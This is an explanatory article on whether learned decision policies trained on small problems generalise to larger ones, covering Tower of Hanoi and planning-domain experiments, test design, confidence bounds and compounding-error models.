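# Size and Length Generalisation: When Policies Trained on Small Problems Are Used on Much Larger Ones

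## What makes one case larger than another

Size generalisation is the ability of a trained decision-making system to keep performing well on problems larger than any in its training data. These problems require a series of choices, such as when a robot crosses a warehouse, a dispatcher puts delivery stops in order, or a program solves a puzzle move by move. Developers usually train such systems on small problems, which are easier to generate and solve, and then use them on large ones. This sometimes works, but performance often drops as the problems grow. In *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a tutorial for operations researchers, Büyüktahtakın (2026) lists generalisation across horizons and problem scales as a remaining difficulty.

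One problem can be larger than another because it has more objects, more agents, a longer description or a longer solution. One of these can grow while another stays the same.

### Policies, instances and training

A *policy* is a rule, here a neural network, that maps the current situation, or state, to the next action. It takes in the state, picks an action, and repeats this from the resulting state until it reaches the goal or runs out of allowed steps. An *instance*, or case, is one concrete problem, such as a particular maze with its start and exit. The *horizon* of an instance is the number of decisions needed to finish it.

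*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of instances by giving each one a context, such as a level number or a list of parameters. The context determines the instance's starting position, rules and rewards, and stays constant until the run ends. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution over contexts from which the training instances are drawn. Size is then a property of the context, and in size generalisation every training context is below some size and every test context is above it. This is harder than the standard machine-learning test, where training and test cases are drawn separately from the same distribution. For example, a routing policy trained on ten-stop problems can do well on new ten-stop problems and still be useless on problems with fifty stops.

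*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) separates the two main ways to train a policy by the feedback they use. In *imitation learning*, an expert demonstrates the task, and training reduces the difference between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, collects pairs of a state and the expert's action in that state, then trains the network to predict the action, much as an image classifier is trained on labelled pictures. The expert can be a person or, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes, a sophisticated controller that needs a lot of computation to run. The controller produces the training data offline, and the network then replaces it and runs in a fraction of the time.

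*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy without demonstrations. The policy acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training makes actions that lead to a higher total reward more likely. The total usually discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is slightly below one. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, setting γ to 1 − 1/T corresponds to a run of about T steps, so the choice of γ already ties training to a size. With γ = 0.99, a reward seven steps away keeps 93% of its weight, while a reward 1,023 steps away keeps about 0.003%.

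### Objects, agents, input length and steps

Those two step counts come from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start on one peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the goal is to move the whole tower to another peg. The player moves one disk at a time from the top of a peg and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to clear the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and put the others back on top of it. If T(n) is the fewest moves for n disks, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take seven moves and ten disks take 1,023.

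In the Tower of Hanoi, an extra disk adds one object and roughly doubles the horizon, but it adds only one number to the description of the state, to record which peg the disk is on. The horizon also depends on the starting position. A ten-disk tower with only the smallest disk out of place is one move from the goal.

Solution length grows at different rates in other puzzles. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, computed shortest solutions for four puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of language models that set difficulty by the number of disks, checkers or blocks. In the checkers puzzle, n red pieces and n blue ones must swap places along a line with a single gap. A piece can slide into the gap or jump into it over one piece of the other colour. Every red piece must pass every blue piece, which takes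 n² jumps, and the solution also needs 2n slides. In block stacking, the player rearranges n blocks into a given set of stacks, moving only top blocks.

| n | Tower of Hanoi, fewest moves | Checkers, fewest moves | Block stacking, average fewest moves in the puzzles of Mannem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 127 | 63 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 120 | 8.4 |

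Blocks are the mildest case, because two moves per block are always enough if the table has room for every block. Each block can be put on the table, and the goal stacks can then be built from the bottom up. The last column gives the average solution length, calculated by dividing the total moves in the collection by the number of puzzles. This average does not increase between seven and ten blocks. The generating procedure discards puzzles that the search failed to solve, which may have removed those with the longest solutions. A small network that Mannem and colleagues fine-tuned on one to seven blocks solved 81% of the puzzles with eight to ten. Since those puzzles do not need more moves on average than seven-block puzzles, the result is good evidence of generalisation to more objects but hardly any evidence of generalisation to longer solutions.

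A maze designer can vary the horizon widely without changing the area. In an open grid of 100 by 100 cells, walking between opposite corners takes 198 steps. If walls leave only a single winding corridor through the same grid, the walk takes about 5,000 steps, and if the exit is next to the start, it takes one.

In a delivery route for one vehicle, the number of stops, the length of the description and the number of decisions all rise together, because each decision is a choice of the next stop. The number of possible orders grows much faster, from 3.6 million for ten stops to more than two billion billion for twenty. With several vehicles, these measures no longer rise together. *Learning to Route Electric Trucks Under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) varies the number of trucks and the number of consecutive stops per truck independently, and a policy trained only with 100 trucks and three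 stops each still performed well on the other combinations.

Each agent, unlike an object, has to act. If a warehouse robot can go in four directions or wait, ten robots have 5^10, or nearly ten million, joint moves at every step. But the extra robots may well shorten the horizon, since they can divide the parcels among themselves.

Input length also depends on how the instance is written down. Drawing a maze at twice the resolution quadruples the number of pixels without changing the maze. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi position fits into ten numbers, but a network that also receives its past moves must process more than a thousand moves by the end of the puzzle.

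### How a fixed set of weights takes in inputs of any size

An ordinary feedforward network cannot run on a larger instance. Its first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights with one column for each input number, so a network built for ten disks has no column for an eleventh. Networks that accept larger inputs apply the same weights repeatedly, in one of four ways.

- **Convolution** slides a small filter, say three cells by three, across a grid and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A larger grid simply means more positions. A network made only of such layers "naturally operates on an input of any size", as *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) has it. Image classifiers can lose this property in their last layer, where full connections force a fixed shape; *Size Matters* (2021) restores it by averaging each feature over the whole image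 before the output.
- **A graph neural network** keeps a vector of numbers for every node of a graph. In each round, a node collects the vectors of its neighbours, combines them by a sum, mean or maximum, and feeds the result, along with its own vector, into an update function. The update function is the same at every node, and the combining step works for any number of neighbours.
- **Attention**, the central operation of transformer networks, uses three weight matrices to turn each input item into a query, a key and a value. It compares each item's query with the keys of all items, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The matrices keep their shape whether there are ten items or ten thousand. Only the table of scores grows.
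- **Recurrence** processes a sequence one item at a time. At each item, the same function combines the new input with a memory vector and produces the next memory vector, so a longer sequence means more repetitions of the same function.

The output also has to grow, because a policy for fifty stops chooses among more actions than a policy for ten. A common solution is to compute one score per stop, again with shared weights, and turn the scores into probabilities.

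A policy that can run on larger problems may still choose bad actions there. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with simple networks whose input is a set. Each network applies one function to every element, combines the results by a sum, a mean or a maximum, and passes the combination through a second function. All three versions run on sets of any size. The set {2, 4}, for example, has sum 6 and mean 3. Repeating every element doubles the sum and leaves the mean unchanged, while adding two zeros leaves the sum unchanged and halves the mean. The task determines which kind of growth applies, and so which network stays right. The load on a truck is a sum, the average demand per customer is a mean, and the distance to the farthest stop is a maximum. Training at a single size is not enough to choose between a sum and a mean. In sets of ten elements,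 the sum is always ten times the mean, so a network can fit the data equally well with either.

Levin and colleagues' experiments support this. They trained all three versions on small sets of one fixed size and tested them on larger ones. The mean did best on large sets when the task was to estimate a statistical property of the source of the points, and the maximum did best when the task was to find the greatest distance of any point from the origin. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which builds on the same theory, stresses that the theory's conditions apply to the task as well as to the network, so the correct answers must also respect the chosen correspondence between small and large inputs.

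Sometimes a model fails on a larger problem because it lacks the information it needs. In a graph neural network, information travels one edge per round, so after ten rounds the node at the start of a maze has received nothing from an exit 200 steps away. Fixed memory imposes a different limit. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model whose memory does not grow with the sequence must eventually fail on tasks where the number of likely answers keeps increasing, unless it can interact repeatedly with outside tools. This is because the model's output depends on the state of its memory, and a fixed memory has a limited number of states.

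### Three kinds of generalisation

*Size generalisation* means maintaining performance on instances larger than any in training, by whatever measure of size has been stated. Block stacking is a standard example. In *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025), a policy trained on five ten-block instances of one version of the problem solves test instances with 20 to 45 blocks.

*Length generalisation* is the same property where size is the length of the input or output sequence. Malach and colleagues define it strictly. A learning method has the property if, for any error rate, there is some training length n₀ such that training on lengths up to n₀ yields, with high probability, a model that stays within that error rate at every length from n₀ upwards. Experiments can't confirm this because they only test lengths up to some maximum, but they can show that a model generalises over a range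 of lengths. One of their models, trained with an external memory on additions of at most five digits, generalised to additions of 1,000 digits, though the gains on the Tower of Hanoi were smaller.

*Horizon generalisation* concerns the number of steps to the goal. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) defines it as a property a policy has if acting optimally for every start and goal less than some distance c apart implies acting optimally for every start and goal. Distance here reflects how hard it is to get from one state to another, and it may differ in the two directions. The definition assumes that the short trips cover the whole state space, so only the pairings of start and goal are new. A policy that has practised short walks in every part of a maze and then crosses the maze from end to end has generalised over the horizon. This is a narrower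 demand than size generalisation, because a policy that moves to a bigger maze must also cope with new states.

The three changes can also occur together. Going from seven disks to ten in the Tower of Hanoi adds objects, lengthens the input a little and multiplies the horizon by about eight, so a drop in success alone is not enough to tell which change caused it.

None of the three definitions specifies whether the policy is trained further before it is used on larger instances. In *zero-shot* use, it gets no further training on them. Kirk and colleagues apply this strictly, ruling out any additional training in the test instances or on data from them. The alternatives are to continue training at the larger size or to train a new policy there. A policy trained at the test size is a useful comparison for transferred policies. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup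 and Delivery Problems* (2026) found that it consistently performed best, and that the transferred policies were slightly worse.

Larger instances can influence a policy even if it is never trained on them. *Graph Contextual Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Directed Controller Synthesis* (2025) describes a procedure that trains a network on one small instance and saves copies during training. It then selects the copy that solves the most instances of intermediate size and uses it on the largest instances. The selected network is applied zero-shot to the largest instances, but not to the intermediate ones, because they were used to select it.

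### Why people train on small cases

For imitation learning, the main computational burden is the expert. A solver that guarantees shortest solutions may have to search a large part of the state space, which grows quickly with problem size. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks on three pegs have 3^n legal positions, or 59,049 for ten disks and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Researchers therefore limit the size of training instances. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trains only on instances with at most 200,000 transitions (possible moves from one state to another), and keeps larger instances for validation and the largest for testing. Larger puzzles also take up more of a dataset because their solutions are longer. In the collection of Mannem and colleagues, the 18 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight to ten disks contain seven times as many moves as the 42 puzzles with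 one to seven.

Running the network itself takes more computation on a larger case. Malach and colleagues note that a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length, so an input ten times as long can require up to a hundred times as much computation at every training step.

Reinforcement learning needs no solver, but it needs complete runs, and it learns little from runs that never earn a reward. Random moves solve a one-disk Tower of Hanoi almost at once. With ten disks there are tens of thousands of positions, and if the only reward is for finishing, the policy has nothing to learn from until it happens to finish. Myers and colleagues point out more generally that the number of possible solutions often grows exponentially with the horizon. They add that the need to collect long runs of data rules out some applications, including health care and robotic manipulation.

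## Testing a policy on cases larger than its training cases

A test of size generalisation measures how a policy's performance changes as instances grow. To design one, a researcher defines size, chooses different sizes for training, validation and testing, and generates enough instances at each size. The researcher then reports the results for each size and compares them with other methods' results on the same instances. When an instance is either solved or not, the usual measure is *coverage*, the share of instances of a given size that the policy solves.

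### Fixing the size axis and separating the sizes

*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) develops a test of this kind for planning domains, which are families of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions, such as all block-stacking problems. The paper defines size as the number of objects, so instances of the same size can contain different objects. In Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, an instance with c children, t trays and s sandwiches has 3c + t + s + 3 objects, and s must be at least c. An instance of size 12 can have two children, one tray and two sandwiches, or one child and a total of six trays and sandwiches. Gros and colleagues pick uniformly at random from all the combinations that give the desired size. If every instance needs a tray, five of the six combinations at size 12 have only one child. A different rule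 for picking would give a different mix of instances at the same size, so anyone reporting results has to state the rule.

Researchers use validation instances to choose among the copies of a network saved during training. In some studies, these instances are the same sizes as the training instances. For example, *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) uses 4 to 9 blocks for both training and validation, then tests on 10 to 17 blocks when the goal is a single tower. Gros and colleagues warn against any overlap, because the copy with the best validation score may generalise only up to the largest size the two sets share. In their block-stacking experiments, training instances have 7 to 14 blocks and validation instances start at 15.

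Researchers also need to keep the largest test sizes out of use until the final evaluation. If they choose a network by validating on problems of up to 50 blocks, new 50-block instances still give a fair estimate of its coverage at 50 blocks, but they are weaker evidence about its coverage at sizes that didn't influence the choice.

Existing test sets are rarely suitable for measuring how a policy performs as problems get larger. The sets from the International Planning Competition mostly contain one or two instances per size, with gaps between sizes, so the measured coverage of one block-stacking policy jumped between 0% and 100%. When Gros and colleagues tested the same policy on new instances generated at every size, its coverage declined steadily. *ASNets* (2019), an earlier study of learned planning policies, also replaced competition instances with its own, because the originals covered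 too narrow a range of difficulty for an informative comparison with search.

### How many instances each size needs

If a policy solves all 30 test instances of some size, the result supports, at 95% confidence, a true coverage of at least about 90%. A policy with coverage p solves all 30 with probability p^30, which is 5% for p = 0.905 and smaller for any lower p. For n instances without a failure, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 1 − 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, gives the same formula in terms of the failure rate. Solving 300 out of 300 raises the bound to 99%. One failure in a small sample lowers the bound considerably, to 85% for 29 out of 30.

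These are Clopper–Pearson bounds, which come directly from the binomial distribution. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them as a safe default for success-or-failure results because they are valid at every sample size. The textbook formula based on the normal distribution is not, and for 30 successes out of 30 it gives an interval of zero width.

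The bounds also require the test runs to be independent draws from one distribution. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying reinforcement-learning policies, meets this condition by resetting the simulator between runs and drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for each one. If a test uses thirty starting positions in one maze, the runs sample only that maze, so the bounds don't extend to other mazes.

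Comparing two policies takes many more runs. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs per policy, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

At each size, Gros and colleagues generate instances until a 90% confidence interval extends at most 5 percentage points to either side of the estimated coverage. By the normal approximation, this takes about 270 instances where coverage is near 50% and about 100 where it is near 90%. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) shows that intervals from rules of this type can miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows. In the paper's calculations for two closely related rules, also at 90% and 5 points, the actual confidence is sometimes below 90%. This happens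 because the width of the interval depends on the results so far. A lucky streak of successes reduces the measured variation, which narrows the interval and can end testing too soon. Budde and colleagues recommend fixing the number of runs in advance, based on the worst case of 50% coverage, and then computing a Clopper–Pearson interval. The shortfall in confidence probably matters little when two policies differ widely in coverage, but a safety claim should not depend on such a rule.

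A claim about a training method needs results from several training runs, because a confidence interval over test instances describes only one trained network. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained networks to keep a running sum modulo 5 over sequences of 1 to 40 numbers, then tested them at length 80. Over seven runs with different random seeds, the baseline network averaged 69% accuracy with a standard deviation of 22 points. A modified network had almost the same average, 71%, but a standard deviation of only 8 points. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) also reports considerable variation between five runs on identical data.

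### Validation instances that grow during training

In their main experiment, Gros and colleagues compared three validation scores for choosing which network to keep from a training run. Their policies are graph neural networks trained to imitate an optimal planner, a program that finds the shortest solutions. Training makes 100 passes over the data, and after each pass the validation score determines whether the current network replaces the best one so far. They applied all three scores to the same training runs, so any difference in the results comes from selection alone.

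One score is the *loss*, the difference between the network's predictions and the optimal planner's values on 12 fixed instances slightly larger than the training ones. Another is the network's coverage on the same instances. The new score, *dynamic coverage*, uses progressively larger instances. Validation starts one object above the largest training size and runs the network on ten new instances. It then moves up one size at a time until coverage falls below 30%, and the score is the sum of the coverages across sizes. Because this requires running only the policy, validation can continue to sizes that the optimal planner cannot solve. Dynamic coverage can also distinguish between two networks that both solve all 12 fixed instances.

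For the final test, the team started at size 1 and stopped when coverage fell below 30% at two sizes in a row. They summarised each coverage curve with two numbers. *Scale* is the largest size reached before that point, and *SumCov* is the sum of the coverages up to it.

| Domain | Training sizes | Scale: loss | Scale: fixed coverage | Scale: dynamic coverage | SumCov: loss | SumCov: fixed coverage | SumCov: dynamic coverage |
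|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 7–14 | 56 | 24 | 59 | 45.4 | 18.0 | 52.3 |
| Ferry (carrying cars by boat) | 8–15 | 107 | 57 | 148 | 72.2 | 37.7 | 99.3 |
| Satellite (taking images) | 8–15 | 25 | 27 | 32 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Transport (delivering by truck) | 8–15 | 23 | 37 | 67 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 41.3 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 8–15 | 67 | 54 | 95 | 37.1 | 26.5 | 51.6 |
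| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 10–17 | 15 | 27 | 32 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 16.3 |
| Gripper (moving balls) | 8–15 | 40 | 27 | 74 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 54.0 |
| Visitall (visiting every grid cell) | 4–49 | 64 | 196 | 484 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 17.1 |
| Logistics (trucks and aeroplanes) | 8–15 | 13 | 15 | 29 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 15.3 |

Dynamic coverage gave the best result in all nine domains on both measures. The gain was small in Blocksworld, where selecting by loss had already given a good network, and large in Transport, Gripper and Visitall. The selected networks reached about two to ten times the largest training size. Neither fixed score was reliably better than the other, since selecting by loss gave the higher Scale in four domains and selecting by fixed coverage did in five. A developer who used either one could have discarded a much better network from the same run.

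The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from using larger instances and how much from using more of them. The fixed set has 12 instances in total, while dynamic validation uses ten at every size and took about eight times as long. Ten instances per size are acceptable for ranking candidates but too few for a published coverage figure. A network with a true coverage of 50% at some size has about a 5% chance of solving two or fewer of the ten, which would end its validation early. Gros and colleagues also observed that dynamic validation often reached sizes close to the largest in the final test, so performance at those sizes influenced the choice of network.

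Scale and SumCov can rank policies differently. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies for Classical Planning* (2025), an earlier version of the work, compared two Blocksworld policies. One reached size 33 with a SumCov of 15.4, and the other reached only size 19 but had a SumCov of 16.1. The first solved a little under half of the instances over its range, while the second solved around 85% over its shorter range. Someone who needs reliable solutions for 15 blocks would choose the second, but someone who can check solutions and fall back on another method might prefer the first. SumCov also depends on how many sizes a domain has. Visitall grids are square, so the domain has only 22 possible sizes up to 484, and its SumCov of 17.1 is not comparable with Ferry's 99.3.

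A single average over the whole test set is a poor measure because it depends on the mix of sizes. A policy that solves everything up to size 20 and nothing above it averages 50% on a test with equal numbers of instances at each size from 1 to 40, but 20% if the test continues to size 100. Reporting the success rate at each size avoids this problem.

### Comparing with a solver and with a policy trained at the test size

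A falling curve may only mean that larger instances are harder for every method. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up also titled *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, compared their policies with LAMA-first, a classical planner that searches for any solution rather than the shortest. Both ran on the same processor, with one minute and 8 GB of memory per instance. Across seven domains from the 2023 planning competition, the best set of policies solved 60% of instances and the planner solved 55%. The policies did better than the planner in Blocksworld (79% against 57%) but worse in Satellite (67% against 86%) and Rovers (38% against 58%). Such results depend on the time limit, because a planner usually solves more instances if it can search for longer.

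A fair comparison of solution quality uses only instances that both methods solve. Otherwise, a method that solves more of the hard instances appears to produce longer solutions. For large routing problems, exact solutions are often unavailable, so the evaluator must also choose which reference solution to compare against.

Comparing a policy trained on small problems with one trained at the test size shows how much performance is lost in the transfer. If a policy trained on 15 objects and one trained on 50 both solve 60% of 50-object instances, the transfer has not lowered the success rate, and the remaining failures have some other cause. In planning, this comparison is often infeasible. Müller and colleagues gave their optimal planner 20 minutes and 64 GB per instance, and it still produced no Blocksworld training data above 16 blocks. A smaller comparison is still possible, for example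 by training one policy on up to 8 blocks and another on up to 14, then testing both at 14.

### When difficulty or step limits change with size

Larger instances can be easier to solve. Gros and colleagues give the example of a random generator for Transport, which can produce an instance with 500 trucks and a single package. That instance is far larger than any training instance, but almost any truck can deliver the package.

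Density can also change without the designer intending it. In a random graph where each pair of nodes is connected with probability 0.1, a node has about 5 neighbours if the graph has 50 nodes and about 50 if it has 500. Lowering the probability to 0.01 in the larger graph keeps the number of neighbours at about 5 but makes the graph ten times sparser. The designer can't keep both density and the number of neighbours constant, so has to fix whichever matters in the application. Varying density at a single size then shows its separate effect.

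Step limits can make a good policy appear to fail. In Blocksworld, moving a block takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down (*Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset*, 2018). Two moves per block are always enough, so a problem with n blocks can always be solved in 4n actions. Gros and colleagues allow 120 + n steps, which is less than 4n once n exceeds 40, and Müller and colleagues allow 100 + n, which is less than 4n once n exceeds 33.

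The limit probably affects the scores. The best Blocksworld policy of Müller and colleagues has a Scale of 55, and the limit at that size is 155 steps. On the competition instances, which had limits on time and memory, the same policy's solutions averaged 232 steps. At least some of those solutions were either for instances with more than 55 blocks or too long for the Scale test. A Scale of 55 is therefore better read as the policy's result under this limit than as the size at which its rule stops working. Researchers can check this by rerunning the failures with twice the limit, and by counting runs that ran out of steps separately from runs that got stuck. Researchers also disagree about how output limits affect puzzle tests of language models.

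The largest size tested also limits the Scale score. Müller and colleagues stopped at size 100 in most domains and at 1,000 in Visitall, and their best set of policies reached the largest available size in eight of ten domains. Its Scale scores in those eight domains are only lower bounds, and they cannot rank two policies that both reached the largest size.

### When the baseline changes with size

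Many studies report a ratio, such as how much faster a learned method is than a conventional one. The ratio can shrink because the learned method gets worse, the conventional one gets better, or both change. Oshin, Ghosh and Theodorou (2026) report an example of each in *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers*.

COSMO is a solver for conic optimisation, a broad class of minimisation problems that arise in control and estimation. It improves a trial solution over many iterations, and its speed depends on settings such as the penalty for violating constraints. Oshin and colleagues trained small networks as policies that choose these settings at every iteration from the current solution and its remaining errors. They trained a separate network on 100 instances of each class of problem, then tested three of the networks, without retraining, on instances 5 and 10 times larger. The baseline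 was COSMO with the best conventionally tuned settings.

| Problem class | Size relative to training | Baseline, median iterations | Learned settings, median iterations | Median speed-up in iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max cut (dividing a graph in two) | 1× | 216 | 86 | 2.5× |
| | 5× | 432 | 204 | 2.1× |
| | 10× | 593 | 316 | 1.9× |
| Robust Kalman filtering (estimating a vehicle's path) | 1× | 318 | 25 | 12.5× |
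| | 5× | 320 | 48 | 6.7× |
| | 10× | 320 | 66 | 4.8× |
| Robust predictive control (planning under uncertainty) | 1× | 66 | 16 | 4.2× |
| | 5× | 46 | 14 | 3.3× |
| | 10× | 43 | 14 | 2.6× |

The speed-up fell in all three classes, but the learned policy clearly failed to transfer only in Kalman filtering. There the baseline needed the same number of iterations at every size, while the learned policy needed more than twice as many at the largest size as at the training size. In predictive control, the learned policy did not get worse, and the speed-up fell because the baseline converged faster on longer problems. In max cut, the number of iterations grew with problem size by a factor of 3.7 for the learned policy and 2.7 for the baseline, so part of the decline comes from harder problems and part from the policy.

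The separate iteration counts show that predictive control transferred better than max cut, although the last column shows that it lost a larger fraction of its speed-up. The study included no policy trained at the larger sizes, so it doesn't show how much of the loss in Kalman filtering further training could recover. The learned policies solved every instance, but 20 instances per size are only enough to support a success rate of at least about 86% at any one size.

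### Scores near the floor

If a policy already fails at the training size, its performance can't drop much on larger cases. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent tries to turn a row of 32 black or white cells entirely white. At each step, the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates every cell based on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Pan trained seven kinds of agent with a limit of 32 steps and tested them with limits of 32 and 64.

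With hidden rules from the training set, the agents succeeded in 6.2% to 8.2% of runs at 32 steps and 5.9% to 7.8% at 64. With new rules, they succeeded in 3.6% to 5.6% of runs at 32 steps and 3.1% to 4.8% at 64. Pan describes a drop of 10–20% at 64 steps and interprets it as a sign that the agents' strategies depend on the horizon. That figure fits the relative drop with new rules, which was about 15%. The drop was less than one percentage point with new rules and at most 0.4 points with training rules.

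The test also does not make the task longer. The row still has 32 cells, the goal is the same, and a run ends as soon as the agent succeeds. An agent that behaved identically under both limits would do at least as well with 64 steps as with 32. But the agents receive the fraction of the time limit that has passed as an input, and this number rises half as fast when the limit doubles. The small drop may well come from this unfamiliar rate, in which case it is weak evidence about whether the agents can solve problems that need more steps.

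When complete success is rare, a finer measure can help, such as the number of cells still wrong at the end. In the horizon test, however, each listed distance from the goal is exactly one minus the success rate. If these distances are taken literally, every failed run ended with all 32 cells wrong, so the distance column adds no information about partial progress.

Pan's reference planner shows how much room there was for improvement. It knows the hidden rule and tries 512 random action sequences before each step, and it succeeded in 18.7% of runs. An agent that explicitly infers the hidden rule reached 20.2% on new rules and 27.3% on the training rules, so the planner's rate is not an upper limit. Pan found that the task was solvable under every rule with 16 cells and 16 steps. A horizon test would be more informative in that setting, provided the agents first reached a high success rate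 at the training horizon.

A floor in the scores can also come from the method rather than the task. Gros and colleagues left out Floortile, a domain in which robots paint floor tiles, because none of their networks solved any instance. A year later, Müller and colleagues changed what the network predicts and how they train it, and their best policy reached a Scale of 62 there.

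## Telling accumulated small errors from a rule that breaks on longer cases

The simplest explanation for a success rate that falls with size is that every step carries the same small risk of error and longer cases have more steps. Suppose a policy chooses a correct action with probability p at every step, independently of all other steps, and a single wrong action ruins the run. The probability of completing H steps is then p^H. Solving p^H = s for H gives the length that the policy completes with probability s:

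H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, the formula gives 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 when p = 0.999. Raising step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the policy's range about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a language model can complete.

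In the Tower of Hanoi, a policy that gets each move right with probability p = 0.999 would solve seven disks (127 moves) in 88% of attempts and ten disks (1,023 moves) in 36%. It follows the same rule equally well at both sizes, so the drop doesn't mean the rule has stopped working. To improve, the policy would need to make fewer slips per move or correct them. If the rule itself fails on longer cases, reducing slips on short ones won't help much.

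### Comparing measured success with the constant-error prediction

Under these assumptions, doubling the length squares the probability of success, as Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). This makes the success lost per doubling of distance a natural measure for goal-reaching policies. It also lets a developer predict success on longer instances and check the result. A policy that solves 95% of 20-step instances should solve 0.95^5, or 77%, of 100-step instances and 60% of 200-step ones. If it solves only 30% at 100 steps, errors accumulating at the old rate do not fully explain the drop. However, the prediction magnifies any uncertainty in the 20-step success rate. If the true rate could be anywhere from 93% to 97%, the prediction for 100 steps ranges from 70% to 86%.

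The prediction is too pessimistic for a policy that can recover from mistakes. Suppose a policy in a corridor 100 steps long moves forward with probability 0.9 and backward with probability 0.1. Its chance of making 100 correct moves in a row is about 3 in 100,000. But each backward step adds only two moves, so the policy reaches the end after about 125 moves on average, and with a limit of 200 moves it almost always succeeds. If only a shortest path counts as success, any backward step is a failure and the same policy scores close to zero.

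Step accuracy can also change during a run. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, it fell as the task went on, partly because language models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. The researchers counted a step as correct if it was the right update from the model's current state, even if that state was already wrong, which separates new mistakes from the consequences of old ones.

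When instances differ in difficulty, a policy can seem to become more reliable as the run goes on, even if its error rate on each instance is constant. Suppose step accuracy is 0.999 on half the instances and 0.98 on the other half. Average success is 52% at 100 steps and 42% at 200, whereas squaring the first figure would predict only 27% at 200. Success is higher than predicted because the easy instances make up most of the successes at 200 steps.

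Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a success-versus-length curve of the usual shapes cannot rule out an error rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same instance provide the missing information. If the error rate is constant within each instance, the chance that two runs of a 100-step instance both succeed equals the chance that one run of a 200-step instance succeeds, which is 42% in the example above. If the 200-step run succeeds less often than the two 100-step runs both do, the error rate rises during the run. The comparison requires independent runs and the same mix of difficulties at both lengths. It also requires some randomness, because a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment repeats the same run.

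The distinction has already changed how researchers interpret one prominent dataset. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots the models' success on software tasks against the time a person needs for them. Ord first found that a constant failure rate fitted the data well, but withdrew that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that failure rates fall during a task. Zhao then analysed METR's repeated runs and found that they did not support a falling rate for any model. In the older of two data releases, the runs suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate could mean that errors compound, or that the difficulty for the model grows faster than the human time. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths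 to tell these explanations apart. This is easy with a maze, because the designer can keep the exit fixed and move the start back along the same route.

### Why imitation can lose more on long runs

In imitation learning, the training data contain only states that the expert visits. One wrong action can put a cloned policy in a state that no demonstration includes, where its next action may be little better than a guess. For example, a car trained on perfect lane-keeping has no example of how to steer back from the edge of the road. The error rate can therefore jump after the first mistake, and the policy may never recover as the corridor policy did.

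Ross and Bagnell bounded the loss from accumulated errors in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument. Let ε be the probability of a wrong action in the states that the expert visits, and let each step earn a reward of at most 1. In a run of H steps, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). A policy that never recovers then loses at most the reward of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all t gives an expected loss of at most εH², and never more than H. The bound grows with the square of H because a longer run has more chances for a mistake and more reward to lose after an early one. With ε = 0.001, a policy that loses all remaining reward after its first mistake has an expected loss of about 5 steps' reward in a run of 100 steps and 19 in a run of 200.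 If each mistake lost only one step's reward, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

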